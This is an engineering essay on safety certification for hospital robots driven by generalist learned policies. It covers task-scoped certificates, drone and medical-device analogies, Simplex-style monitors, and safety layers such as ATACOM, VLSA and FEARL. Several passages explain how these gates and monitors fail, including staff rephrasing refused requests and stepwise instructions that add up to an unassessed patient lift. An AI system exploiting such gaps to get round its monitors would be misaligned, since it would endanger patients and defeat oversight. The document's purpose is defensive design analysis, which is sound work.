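Analysts can truthfully claim to have covered whatever they can list. For Task C, they could list the patients, chairs and rooms they considered, and show that they examined every command in their control diagram in all four ways. They could also list the conditions they tested, such as lighting, clothing and sudden loads. Another team could check each of these claims.

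Analysts can't claim to have found every hazard. Siddique points out that nobody can verify before deployment that a hazard analysis is complete, and that experienced engineers who analyse the same system will legitimately produce different results.

Two teams that work separately can at least estimate how much they have missed. If one finds n₁ hazards, the other finds n₂, and m appear on both lists, the total is roughly

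N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose two teams find 40 and 30 hazards, with 20 in common. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60, and together they have found 50, so about ten are missing. The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. If both teams start from the same model's list, their findings will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. The estimate also leaves out hazards that neither team could have imagined.

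Some hazards will become apparent only through accidents and near misses. Companies rarely share their incident records because of liability and trade secrets, so a hospital with one robot may not learn for years about a hazard that another hospital has already encountered.

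## Can a certificate be limited to named tasks?

Task-scoped certification limits a certificate to named tasks under stated conditions. Engineers can finish a hazard analysis for folding towels in a closed room, but not for everything the staff might ask the hospital robot to do. An assessor could therefore certify the robot for folding towels and give no assurance about its other tasks.

Limiting the certificate to named tasks would also ease the problem with integrity levels. A robot that only folds laundry needs PL a for the stop that protects people at the door, even if its checkpoint could also lift a patient. The highest-level rule covers only the safety functions that people rely on, and nobody relies on a laundry robot to hold a patient up. However, the robot must then never try to lift a patient.

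### What the scope has to name

"Certified for laundry" is too vague to assess. The scope has to cover every factor that could change the risk, and there are at least seven. The table gives an illustrative scope for Task A.

| What the scope names | Example for the laundry room | A change that would fall outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Fold and stack dry towels and sheets | Strip a bed |
| Tools | A soft gripper on each arm | A steam iron |
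| Objects | Clean linen weighing up to 2 kg | Used linen that may have a needle in it |
| People present | Nobody while the arms are moving | A patient who has wandered in |
| Place | One named room with the door shut | The corridor outside |
| Robot body | The model as delivered | The same model with stronger arm motors |
| Checkpoint | One version, identified by a digital fingerprint of its weights | A version retrained to fold fitted sheets |

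The hospital can check the last two when it installs the robot and after each update. The other five can change while the robot is working, so someone or something has to keep checking them.

A certificate's scope resembles the intended use in a machine's manual, but a narrow scope doesn't relieve the manufacturer of responsibility for foreseeable misuse. If a robot visibly responds to "help him up", the manufacturer can easily foresee that a busy nurse will say it. Forbidding this in the manual is only a warning, which is the last resort under ISO 12100.

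How broadly to define a task is a matter of judgement. "Handle linen" covers more work than "fold towels", including riskier work such as pulling a sheet from under a patient. Very narrow tasks are easier to test, but there are soon too many to test separately. Twenty tasks in five rooms with two grippers make 200 combinations, and a manufacturer would have to argue that some are similar enough to share evidence.

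### Robot standards already assess applications

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot installations, doesn't use the term "collaborative robot". The British edition, BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), explains in its introduction that only an application can be developed and validated as collaborative. IDEC, which sells safety components, quotes the new definition of a collaborative application as one that contains "one or more collaborative tasks". The American version, ANSI/A3 R15.06, makes the same change, according to Manufacturing Dive.

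An application in this sense includes the objects the robot handles, the surrounding machinery and the task program. The standard's example of why this matters compares a small hot metal bolt with a large box of paper tissues. Any integrator would be familiar with the first four or five rows of the table above.

A conventional robot has a separate task program for each job, which the integrator can read, test and lock. In a generalist robot, the nearest equivalent is an instruction combined with a checkpoint. The instruction may be new each time, and the checkpoint is the same for every job. So the standard supports the idea of certifying tasks, but it is written for tasks that an integrator can install.

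ISO 10218-2 also applies only where the public has no access and the people nearby are working adults, which rules out Task B because of its visitors. It excludes providing healthcare to people or lifting them, which rules out Task C. Task A might qualify if the laundry room is closed to the public, though ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) also excludes hazards from a mobile platform's movement when it carries a robot arm.

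ISO 13482 covers personal and commercial service robots, so it could apply to the corridor. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* describes the second edition, which will replace the 2014 edition, as a final draft in the approval phase. The standard isn't intended for industrial or medical applications, so it covers Task C only if helping a patient stand counts as personal care rather than medical treatment. A robot running one checkpoint could fall under three sets of requirements in a single shift.

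Safety standards also have a gap for humanoids. Cutting the power is the usual way to make a machine safe, but it creates a hazard with a two-legged robot, which falls over without power. ISO 3691-4, for driverless trucks, excludes such robots, and ISO 10218 doesn't deal with the risks of mobility, according to a 2025 notice from the British trade association MTA. ISO is writing ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, to cover industrial robots that have to balance actively. By June 2026, ISO listed it at stage 30.20, meaning the committee was consulting on a draft. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported in September that neither this standard nor the new ISO 13482 was out. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* says that work on ISO 25785-1 began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable,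 which would put publication around mid-2028.

ISO 25785-1 covers only the robot. ISO will separately develop a second part to cover applications. ISO's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots*, an earlier-stage draft for robots that don't have to balance, is divided the same way. Humanoid makers may therefore have a standard for the robot well before integrators have one for its applications. ISO 25785-1 no longer applies if the same humanoid is moved from a factory to a shop or home. For those settings, ISO refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482.

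### The evaluation of Digit

Agility Robotics makes Digit, a humanoid robot that carries plastic containers in warehouses. The company's *Beyond the Hype* reports that Digit passed a field evaluation at an e-commerce customer's fulfilment site. Deploid's *agility robotics*, a news listing, dates the announcement to 25 November 2025. The evaluator was a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory, a private laboratory that the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, has recognised as competent to test and certify certain products. Agility does not name the laboratory or the customer.

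Agility says such evaluations cover mechanical, shock and interaction hazards on site. They help the customer meet its general legal duty to keep the workplace free from recognised hazards.

Agility acknowledges that the result applies to one site. Field evaluations also typically check only part of what a product standard requires, and they avoid tests that would damage the equipment. Agility doesn't mention any assessment of Digit's learned models. The evaluation probably didn't cover work beside people either, because, according to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, every Digit in the field works behind physical barriers whenever its movement or balance could endanger employees. In September 2026 the company unveiled a new humanoid designed to work close to people, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), but the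 earlier result doesn't extend to that model.

"OSHA-recognized" refers to the laboratory, but it is easy to misread as an endorsement of the equipment the laboratory certifies. OSHA doesn't approve or endorse products, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

Agility has since used this site-specific result more broadly. The company credits it with allowing Digit to move from a job at the shelving where warehouse orders are assembled to one recycling empty containers. *Safeguarding America's Humanoid Future*, Agility Robotics' paper for US policymakers, calls the result an approval "enabling expanded commercial deployment in logistics environments". A company that has passed once does know how to prepare for the next site. But that site still needs its own evaluation, which a buyer who reads only the policy paper might not realise.

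US rules for electrical equipment include an even narrower route. According to OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions for NRTLs and NRTL Applicants*, a manufacturer can itself determine that custom-made equipment is safe for its intended use by a particular customer, who must keep the test data for inspectors. This would suit a machine built for one laundry better than a robot sold to hundreds of hospitals.

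### Drones: one aircraft, several assurance levels

Aviation authorities already grade the risk of some operations instead of grading the aircraft. Many use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) for drone flights that are too risky for the simplest rules but don't need the full certification required for a passenger plane. JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, developed SORA and released version 2.5 in 2024.

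The operator first describes the flight, including its location, height and aircraft. The operator then uses a table to look up a ground risk class from the drone's size and speed and the number of people per square kilometre below. Measures such as a parachute can lower this class. Next, the operator finds the air risk class, from a to d, which reflects the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft. The two classes together determine a Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL), from I to VI.

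Over a fenced-off field in the countryside, a drone two metres across that flies at up to 30 metres per second has ground risk class 1 and would normally have air risk class b, which together give SAIL II. Over a suburb with 3,000 people per square kilometre, the same drone has ground risk class 6 and would usually have air risk class c, which give SAIL V. A parachute good enough to lower the ground risk class by one reduces the level to SAIL IV.

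The SAIL determines how well the operator must meet a list of safety objectives, such as maintenance, crew training and the design of the drone, and how strong the proof must be. The operator can declare that it meets many of them at the low levels, but a third party has to check at the high levels. Each higher level also corresponds to a tenfold lower rate of losing control, from about once in 100 flight hours at SAIL II to once in 100,000 at SAIL V. In the European Union, a drone needs a type certificate for SAIL V.

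This is close to what the hospital wants. Risk depends on the machine, the place and the people together, so the same machine needs only modest evidence for low-risk work but much more for dangerous work. SORA also has a separate step for containment. If the drone could stray from a quiet field into a crowded town, the operator must show that it will stay over the field, and the requirements for this can be stricter than those for the flight itself.

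The comparison is weaker for the boundary. A drone's permitted area is defined by coordinates and heights, so a simple independent device can use satellite positioning to check that the drone stays inside it. No instrument measures whether a robot is still doing a named task, such as folding laundry. SORA's ground risk also centres on one type of accident, in which the operator loses control and the drone hits someone. The hospital robot can injure a patient without any loss of control, by competently carrying out the wrong action.

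### Medical devices with several functions

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a policy for products in which only some functions need its review. It dates from July 2020 and follows a 2016 law. A function is a distinct purpose of the product, so software that stores, transfers and analyses data has three. The FDA reviews the function that needs clearance or approval before sale, and assesses the others only for whether they could affect that function's safety or effectiveness.

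The manufacturer first asks whether an unreviewed function affects the reviewed one, for example through shared data or computing power. If it does, the manufacturer asks whether the effect could increase risk or harm performance, and includes any such effect in the hazard analysis and the application. The FDA encourages manufacturers to separate the functions in the product's design because this makes the assessment easier. Changing an unreviewed function doesn't normally require a new review unless the change could significantly affect the reviewed one.

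The FDA already regulates powered patient lifts as medical devices, so it might well treat Task C the same way. Folding laundry would then be the "other" function, and the FDA could largely ignore it if an adequately separated program did the folding.

With one shared checkpoint, the manufacturer would have to answer yes at the first step for every other task, and retraining for any of them could require a new review. The FDA policy also assumes a list of functions, which a robot that accepts any sentence as an instruction doesn't have. The FDA's question about the unreviewed part still applies, though. The hospital's assessor needs to know whether teaching the robot to fold towels could make it more dangerous to patients, not how well it folds them.

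### Where the boundary gives way

The robot has to compare the scope for Task A with a spoken request and a camera image, so the scope may be less precise in use than it looks in writing.

The wording of a command may not show whether a certificate limited to named tasks covers it. If the certificate covers folding blankets, a nurse's request to "fold the blanket on bed four" appears to be in scope even when a patient is lying under the blanket. "Clear the bed" could mean removing a tray, stripping the sheets or moving the person. The nurse and any colleague in the room would know which, but a language model given only the words can't determine it, and one also given an image may miss a thin patient under a heap of bedding.

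Requests that are harmless separately can also add up to a riskier task. A nurse who needs help with a patient might ask the robot to grip one end of a folded towel, then to hold it tighter, then to raise its arm by 40 centimetres. If the patient is holding the other end, the robot has just done Task C with a checkpoint that nobody assessed for it, at a speed and force suited to linen. The nurse may not have meant to get around the rules. A program that checks each instruction separately would accept all three, so the program has to keep a record of what the robot has already done and who is holding the other end of the towel.

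Finally, the conditions may change after the robot has started, so checking the room once at the beginning isn't enough.

The gate is whatever decides whether a task may start and continue. If it fails, a patient can be exposed to an uncertified task, so it is a safety function by the usual definition, and engineers have to assign it a performance level (PL) or safety integrity level (SIL). On the risk graph, a serious injury that the patient can hardly avoid requires at least PL d. This matches the defaults in ISO 10218-2, which, according to IBF Solutions, requires PL d or SIL 2 for both the protective stop and the enabling function, which lets a robot move only while a person holds a switch.

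*Initiation Safety* (Meng and Cruz, 2026) describes a small gate of this kind built for a different purpose: deciding whether a robot should take its first hard-to-undo social action, such as greeting a stranger or reaching for something a person is holding. The humanoid stands in a doorway and estimates how interested a passer-by is. It may first turn its head or body to see how the person responds, but the module that controls these movements cannot make it speak. Only the gate can release the first word, and it does so when the estimate is high enough and the person has shown sustained attention. In a replay of one recorded encounter, a simple threshold would have released a greeting after about 3 seconds, while the gate would have released it after about 10.

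That is one encounter, and Meng and Cruz have only proposed the user study that would show whether people prefer the result. Two features of the design would still be useful in the hospital. The policy can't start anything by itself, and the gate's threshold is a setting separate from the weights, so the operator can read and change it after an incident. Meng and Cruz also leave open whether one policy can suit every robot, or whether homes, shops and clinics each need their own safety case.

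### How good would the gate have to be?

The expected number of out-of-scope tasks that start each day is

E = N × n × s × m

where N is the number of robots, n is the number of instructions each one receives in a day, s is the share of instructions that are out of scope, and m is the share of those that the gate wrongly accepts.

If 100 robots each receive 200 instructions a day, the fleet receives 20,000. If one instruction in 100 is out of scope and the gate catches 99% of those, one instruction in 10,000 results in an uncertified task. That is two a day across the fleet, or about 730 a year. A hospital with one robot would have one such task roughly every 50 days, which is rare enough for staff to believe that the gate works.

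These inputs are invented, but they aren't biased against the gate. If each robot works 16 hours a day, it starts an uncertified task about once every 800 hours. PL d allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours, so this rate is 1,250 times the limit. To meet the limit, no more than one instruction in 12.5 million could end in an uncertified task.

Most of these tasks would be harmless, such as folding a curtain or fetching a chair that wasn't on the list. If only one in 200 involved touching a patient, the fleet would have one such event every 100 days, and the rate per robot would still be about six times the PL d limit. The manufacturer would also need evidence for the one-in-200 figure, which depends on what nurses ask for and could change when the hospital moves the robot to another ward.

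A stricter gate also refuses more legitimate instructions. If it wrongly refuses 1% of the 19,800 legitimate instructions it receives each day, that is 198 mistakes. It also correctly refuses 198 of the 200 out-of-scope instructions, so half of all refusals are mistakes. Staff who notice this will learn to rephrase a request until the gate accepts it. When the request is out of scope, each attempt raises the chance that the gate will wrongly accept at least one version.

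### Ways to enforce the scope

A hospital can make the boundary depend less on language. The main options differ in what they check and in what they miss.

| Method | What it checks | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed task menu | Which of a few approved tasks the user selected | The robot applies an approved task to the wrong object or person |
| Zone | Where the robot is | Someone brings a patient into the zone |
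| Tool interlock | Which tool is attached | The robot causes harm with a permitted tool or with its arm |
| Human authorisation | Whether a trained person agreed | The person approves out of habit or misjudges what the robot will do |

With a fixed menu, staff press a button and ordinary software sends the policy an instruction that the manufacturer has tested. Engineers can develop that software to PL d by established methods. The towel trick no longer works, because nobody can ask the robot to raise its arm by 40 centimetres. But the menu can't ensure that the policy carries out the instruction correctly, so the evidence for each approved task has to cover that.

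Hospitals that want to keep spoken instructions could have a language model choose a task from the menu and the user confirm it on a screen. A misunderstanding would then lead to the wrong approved task instead of an unapproved one. This is an improvement for laundry and carts, but it doesn't help much if "help patient stand" is on the same menu and the robot starts it while the patient is asleep.

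Restricting a robot to a zone doesn't require any understanding of the task. The simplest zone is a laundry room with a locked door that the robot can't open, and Digit's barriers do much the same in a warehouse. In a larger area, a position sensor with its own integrity level can stop the robot at a set boundary. Zones are much less useful on a ward, where the robot would fold a blanket and lift a patient at the same bed.

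A tool interlock can separate those two tasks by limiting how much force the robot can apply with each tool. Lifting a 1-kilogram stack of towels takes about 10 newtons, while supporting most of an adult's weight takes several hundred. The hospital could fit the robot with a light gripper for linen and a padded support for patients, each with a coded connector. A safety controller reads the code and allows high force only with the padded support. With the gripper attached and the arm limited to 50 newtons, the robot can't lift a patient, even if told to. It could still unbalance a frail person who is already standing, so the interlock mainly makes mistakes less severe rather than preventing them.

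Human authorisation returns the decision to someone who understands the situation. Checking 200 instructions a day for ten seconds each would take a nurse 33 minutes per robot, and after the first week each check would probably last only one second. If only Task C needs authorisation, perhaps eight times a day, the nurse has time to check the patient's feet and the wheelchair brakes properly. The nurse could authorise the task by turning a key or holding an enabling switch. The key is better because letting go of the switch would stop the robot in the middle of a lift.

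These methods can be combined. In the laundry room, a locked door and a weak gripper might be enough for the hospital to allow any instruction, since neither depends on what the model understands. On the ward, the robot could accept only menu tasks, with the padded support attached and a nurse's key required for each lift. The manufacturer could count the protections as independent if no single mistake defeats them all. This rules out using the same language model to read the request, choose the tool and tell the nurse what is about to happen.

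## Can separate safety functions contain a policy that has no integrity level?

A locked door or a weak gripper protects people whatever the policy does. Similarly, when a robot moves among people, a policy with no integrity level can choose the movements while a much simpler function with the required level slows or stops any movement that could injure someone.

### The Simplex pattern

Control engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. They first used it to try out new controllers on machines where a mistake could be dangerous. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller does the work but is not guaranteed to be safe. A safe controller can do little, often only stop the machine. A safety monitor checks the machine's state and hands control to the safe controller before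 the situation becomes dangerous.

On the hospital's corridor cart (Task B), the policy would be the high-performance controller. A laser scanner and a small safety computer would be the monitor, and the safe controller would just apply the brakes. The monitor, the safe controller and the switch between the two controllers all need PL d, but the policy needs no integrity level. The cart should need a larger gap to restart than the gap that makes it stop, or it will keep stopping and starting whenever someone stands near the limit.

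Nesti and colleagues ran a neural network controller and a safe controller on one chip, divided into two isolated domains. The neural network ran under an ordinary operating system in one domain. The other contained the safe controller, the monitor and the connections to the motors. If the neural network's domain crashes, is compromised by a cyberattack or produces its output too late, the safe controller can still take over. The design worked on a balancing pendulum and a small rover.

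*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes Simplex as separating capability from authority. The learned controller can do the job, but it may control the motors only while the monitor's conditions hold. Otherwise a safe controller takes over, which doesn't have to be able to do the job. The monitor can also leave the learned controller in charge and block or change a single action, which engineers call shielding.

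However, the monitor has to act while the safe controller can still recover. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, point out that this limits the learned controller to states from which the safe one is certain to recover. A crude safe controller therefore restricts even an excellent policy. They gave a mobile robot several safe controllers to choose from, which enlarged the set of permitted states. The robot stayed safe when they introduced faults and when a controller trained by imitation was driving. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst.

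### Keeping robots and people apart

The monitor on the cart needs to know how close is too close. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot must always be able to stop before a person reaches it. The minimum distance is

Sₚ = vₕ(Tᵣ + Tₛ) + vᵣTᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z_d + Zᵣ

Here vₕ is the person's speed towards the robot, vᵣ is the robot's speed towards the person, Tᵣ is the time the system takes to react, Tₛ is the time the robot then takes to stop, and Sₛ is the distance it covers while braking. The last three terms are allowances for how far a hand or foot can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it (C) and for the uncertainty in the positions of the person (Z_d) and the robot (Zᵣ).

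Suppose the cart moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds, and then stops in 0.4 seconds over 0.2 metres. A person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s. According to the survey *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), engineers assume this speed if the robot doesn't measure how fast people are moving.

- The person covers 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.8 metres before the cart has stopped.
- The cart covers 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 metres before it starts to brake.
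- The cart covers another 0.2 metres while braking.

That makes 1.1 metres before allowances. If the allowances come to 0.3 metres, the cart has to begin stopping when the person is 1.4 metres away. Most of the distance comes from the person's movement, which is typical. In *Safe physical HRI* (2019), a robot arm that reacted in 0.1 seconds and stopped in 0.43 seconds needed 0.85 metres for the person's movement alone.

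The same calculation shows why the cart shouldn't depend on the policy to stop it. The VLA described at the start computes new movements only every 1.6 seconds. If the cart relied on it to detect people, the reaction time could be 1.6 seconds or more, and the distance before allowances would grow from 1.1 to 5 metres.

Engineers can also use the formula to set a speed limit that changes with distance. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) solves it for the robot's speed. If a is the robot's deceleration, S is the current distance and C now stands for all the allowances together, the limit is

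v_max = √(vₕ² + (aTᵣ)² + 2a(S − C)) − aTᵣ − vₕ

The cart in the example brakes at 2.5 m/s². Without allowances, it may travel at 1.7 m/s when the nearest person is 2 metres away, 1 m/s at 1.1 metres and 0.41 m/s at half a metre. At 16 centimetres it must be stationary. In a busy corridor people pass within half a metre all the time, so the cart would crawl for much of the day. It could go faster if the monitor measured which way people are walking, but the manufacturer would then have to show that this measurement is reliable enough.

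The guarantee depends on the assumed walking speed. If a visitor runs at 3 m/s, the cart needs 1.8 metres instead of 1.1. DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, uses the same 1.6 m/s for laser scanners that monitor a three-dimensional space, and notes that such scanners may need extra distance depending on the application.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 makes the distance formula binding for industrial robots, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. The standard doesn't cover Task B, but a manufacturer could use the same method for it.

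### Limiting force when contact is allowed

Separation monitoring can't protect the patient in Task C because it doesn't permit any contact. The robot would have to stop 16 centimetres from the patient it is meant to help. Engineers instead use power and force limiting, which lets a moving robot touch someone if the contact is gentle enough.

*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes the limit in terms of energy. The body region is treated as a spring with stiffness k that can take a force of at most F_max. Setting the energy of the collision equal to the energy this spring can absorb gives a maximum speed of

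v_max = F_max / √(μk), where μ = mᵣmₕ / (mᵣ + mₕ)

Here mᵣ is the mass of the robot's moving parts and mₕ is the mass of the body region. In an invented example, the arm has an effective mass of 10 kg, the body region has a mass of 40 kg, the stiffness is 25 newtons per millimetre and the force limit is 150 newtons. The arm may then move at up to 0.34 m/s. Halving the force limit for a frail patient halves this speed limit, while padding that makes the contact four times softer doubles it.

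This calculation covers a brief impact after which the body part can move away. ISO 10218-2 distinguishes this from clamping, where the body part is trapped, for example between the robot arm and the back of a chair. The motors can keep pushing after the first impact, so engineers have to limit their force too. The standard gives force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body, based on when contact becomes painful. The limits are guidance, but integrators must measure the actual forces and pressures.

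Force limits are a poor fit for Task C because supporting a patient takes several hundred newtons, which could exceed a limit chosen to make accidental contact harmless. A wide padded support reduces the pressure, but the manufacturer would still need evidence that frail patients can tolerate the force.

The second problem is that a force limiter can't make the policy hold on to a falling patient. The manufacturer could add another safety function: a load sensor in the support detects the patient's weight, and a mechanical damper lowers the arm slowly, whatever the policy commands. Neither part requires scene recognition. But lowering the patient is safe only while the chair is still behind them. Once the patient has taken a step, the safe controller can no longer make the situation safe, which is the limit Jäger and colleagues describe. The manufacturer might therefore limit the task to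 standing up in front of a locked wheelchair, and have a nurse take over before the patient walks.

### Safety layers for generalist policies

Researchers have begun to add separate safety functions to generalist policies. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (Tölle, Gruner and colleagues, 2025) adds a layer called ATACOM to Octo, an openly available generalist policy. Engineers write each safety rule as a smooth function of the robot's state that must not rise above zero. ATACOM uses these rules and a model of how the robot moves to work out which directions of movement keep the robot within the limits, and converts every command from the policy into a movement in one of those directions.

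They tested the layer on a real arm playing air hockey. The arm had to keep its tool on the table's surface, avoid hitting the table and stay within its joint limits. With the layer, it broke none of these rules at any stage of the policy's fine-tuning, and its scoring improved steadily. Without the layer, the violations were severe and became worse with more training, even though all the demonstrations were safe.

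ATACOM's guarantee doesn't depend on a network recognising anything, because the joint sensors measure the arm's position and the table doesn't move. These conditions also make the test easier than working in a hospital would be. Someone has to write every rule in advance, which Tölle and colleagues acknowledge can be demanding, and a rule about patients would require reliably measuring where the patients are.

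Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, try to get that information from cameras. A vision-language model reads the instruction and names the one object most likely to be in the way. Another learned model finds this object in the image, and a depth camera supplies its shape. The software then draws one ellipsoid around the obstacle and another around the robot's hand. A control barrier function, a rule that keeps a system inside a safe region, limits how fast the gap between them may shrink. With the paper's settings, the gap may close at up to 1 m/s when it is 10 cm wide, but only at 0.1 m/s when it is 1 cm wide. The software changes the policy's command only as much as needed to obey this limit.

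Hu and colleagues ran 1,600 simulated episodes with obstacles near the target or in the robot's path. On its own, the π0.5 policy avoided collisions in 17.1% of them; with the safety layer, it did so in 68.9%. When the hand could move but not rotate, the figures were 18.7% and 77.9%. Task completion also rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the robot knocked fewer things over, but in the longest tasks it fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Avoiding an obstacle can move the robot into positions that were rare in its training data, where the policy may behave erratically.

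They also prove that the hand will never hit the obstacle, yet 31% of the episodes included a collision. The proof assumes that the learned models choose the right object and that the ellipsoid encloses all of it. Most of these collisions happened because the assumptions were false, and some happened because the layer protects only the hand, not the rest of the arm. Zheng and colleagues describe the general problem that a robot's reasoning can be formally correct and still be wrong about the real world, for example if a pedestrian is missing from its description of the scene.

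*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* divides its policy, FEARL, into a large module that sends summaries and a small module that chooses the action. The safety rules don't rely on learned perception, because the small module gets distances or the robot's position directly from sensors. The small module has two layers of 32 units, and the verification covers every summary the large module could send it, so a hallucination can't cause a forbidden action in the verified region.

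In simulation, that region made up between 78.9% and 99.4% of the possible inputs. The verification relies on sampling, so up to 0.5% of the verified region may still be unsafe. Outside the verified region, a shield checks each action and replaces unsafe ones. With the shield, none of the simulated robots broke a safety rule, but the success rate of the version built on a VLA fell from 80.1% to 68.2%. A real wheeled robot made 18 runs with the shield and 18 without it, and completed 61.1% in both cases. It collided in 27.8% of the runs without the shield and in none of the runs with it, but 18 runs are too few to show that collisions are rare when the shield is on.

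The simulated indoor robot used 11 laser measurements across the 180 degrees in front of it. If the beams were evenly spaced, neighbouring ones would be about 30 centimetres apart at a distance of 1 metre, so someone's leg could fit between them. The proof would still be valid, but it would apply to a laser reading that had missed the leg.

| Protection | What it has to know | Where this comes from | What it leaves out |
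|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor scanner and brakes | How far away the nearest person or object is | Laser scanner | Harm that doesn't depend on distance |
| ATACOM | The robot's own position and the fixed limits | Joint sensors and rules that engineers write | Any danger without a rule |
| VLSA | Which object is in the way, and its shape | Learned models and depth cameras | Other obstacles, and the rest of the arm |
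| FEARL | Distances ahead or the robot's position | Laser scanner or positioning system | Dangers outside the sensors' view |

Of the four, VLSA is the only one whose guarantee depends on learned perception. It is also the only one that can treat objects differently according to the task, for example by letting the robot touch the bowl it is supposed to pick up.

### NVIDIA's Halos and Agility's Digit

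NVIDIA sells a commercial version of this separation called Halos for Robotics. It launched on 22 June 2026, and NVIDIA (2026) calls it the industry's first full-stack safety system for robots. It combines the robot computer described earlier with operating software and example applications. Agility Robotics is the first company to use parts of it in a humanoid. The information below comes from these two companies, which both have products to sell.

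| Part | Status according to NVIDIA |
|---|---|
| Halos Core, the operating software | "Certified to automotive safety standards" in a technical article, but the press release mentions only an inspection by TÜV SÜD for the car standard ISO 26262 |
| The isolated safety processor | "SIL 3 capable" |
| The computer, software and sensor connection for robots | TÜV Rheinland was inspecting them for certification readiness in June 2026 |
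| The forklift that loads trailers | TÜV Rheinland has inspected the concept |
| Digit's system for detecting people | Agility is integrating the computer and Halos Core, with third-party certification planned |

"SIL 3 capable" means that engineers can use the processor in a safety function that needs SIL 3. They still have to design that function and show that all of it, including the sensors and brakes, reaches SIL 3. Halos Core was only in early access at launch, and NVIDIA says its robotics middleware isn't yet available for safety applications.

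Companies that build on Halos can have their work inspected by a laboratory that NVIDIA runs, then take the result to an independent certifier. A US accreditation body has recognised the laboratory as competent and impartial. The inspection can save work because the certifier needn't examine the computer from scratch each time. Independent certification remains important, though, because NVIDIA is inspecting how well customers have used its own products.

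Agility plans to use the laboratory to check Digit's safety software and AI components against IEC 61508, ISO 13849 and ISO/IEC TR 5469. ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a report without binding requirements, so meeting it proves less than meeting the other two. The plan centres on detecting people safely. Neither company announces an integrity level for the policy that moves Digit's arms, and the policy wouldn't need one if a separate safety function were good enough. But if Digit relies on a learned detector to protect people, that detector is part of the safety function and has to reach the required level.

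### When stopping is dangerous

The simplest safe controller cuts the power, which makes a two-legged robot fall over. A robot 1.7 metres tall can then hit someone standing 1.7 metres from its feet, beyond the 1.1 metres calculated for the cart.

According to heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, Digit's emergency stop keeps the motors powered until the robot can come to rest without falling, which is known as a category 1 stop. Digit also has a safety controller with functions at PL d.

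With this kind of stop, the software that keeps the robot balanced has to work during an emergency, which makes it part of the safety function. In the G1 humanoid described earlier, a learned controller does the balancing. If a manufacturer removed the integrity requirement from the policy, the balance controller would still have to meet it. Balancing is narrower and easier to specify than following any instruction, but nobody has an established way to show that a large learned balance controller reaches PL d. The hospital could avoid the problem by buying a robot with a wide, heavy base on wheels.

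### Should a guard understand the scene?

None of these functions would prevent a semantic hazard, such as the robot handing a cup of water to a patient who must fast before surgery. Engineers disagree about whether the component that refuses an action should try to recognise such hazards.

Reichwein (2026) argues in *The Qualification Doesn't Transfer* that "the layer that refuses must not interpret." Reichwein, who has worked on industrial control systems for decades, wants this layer to have fixed limits and responses, and to be simple enough that engineers can list in advance everything it might do. If a model judges whether a movement is acceptable, the uncertainty has only moved from the policy to the guard, and someone may be able to word a request so that the guard fails to refuse. Reichwein runs a company in this field and stands to gain if buyers agree.

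Sinha and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that a robot doing many tasks in many places may need guardrails that are "safety generalists", able to recognize danger across everything the robot does. They list some early attempts, such as using language models to check a robot's possible actions, but call the problem open.

Reichwein's argument is stronger for any function that needs an integrity level. A guard that can interpret as much as the policy is as hard to specify and test as the policy, and it may miss the same hazards. A guard that did no better than the current models in the hidden-danger tests described earlier would also miss more than one hazard in four, while even SIL 1 allows only one failure in ten.

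Taken literally, though, the rule would exclude too much, because even the software in a laser scanner has to distinguish a leg from dust. FEARL's safety module is a neural network, but its developers can check most of what it does in advance. Whether engineers can specify and check the guard's behaviour beforehand matters more than whether the guard interprets anything.

A guard can also interpret the scene narrowly. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) describes a Simplex monitor for a VLA that drives a simulated car. The monitor compares the model's predicted path with the current navigation command and hands control to a rule-based planner if they conflict, for example if the command is to turn left and the path goes right. A hospital robot could similarly compare the task chosen from the menu with where the arm is heading. However, the simulator gave the planner the exact position of every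 other vehicle, an advantage no real robot has.

*Synergistic Simplex* describes a design in which the safety layer and the learned layer exchange information in both directions, and shows that the original guarantees still hold under stated assumptions. On the hospital cart, it is easy to send scanner data to the policy, which can then plan a route around a nearby person before the brakes are needed. Information sent from the policy to the safety layer needs more care, because an error in it could weaken the protection.

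The two positions are compatible if the interpreting guard can only add restrictions. The rated scanner and brakes would protect people from collisions, and a language model acting as the guard could also block the robot from handing over the water. If the model fails to detect the danger, the patient is no worse off than without it, provided the nurses don't start to rely on it. If it blocks a safe handover, the staff lose some time. In Task C, wrongly stopping the robot during the lift could hurt someone, so the guard should be able to block the task only before the lift begins.

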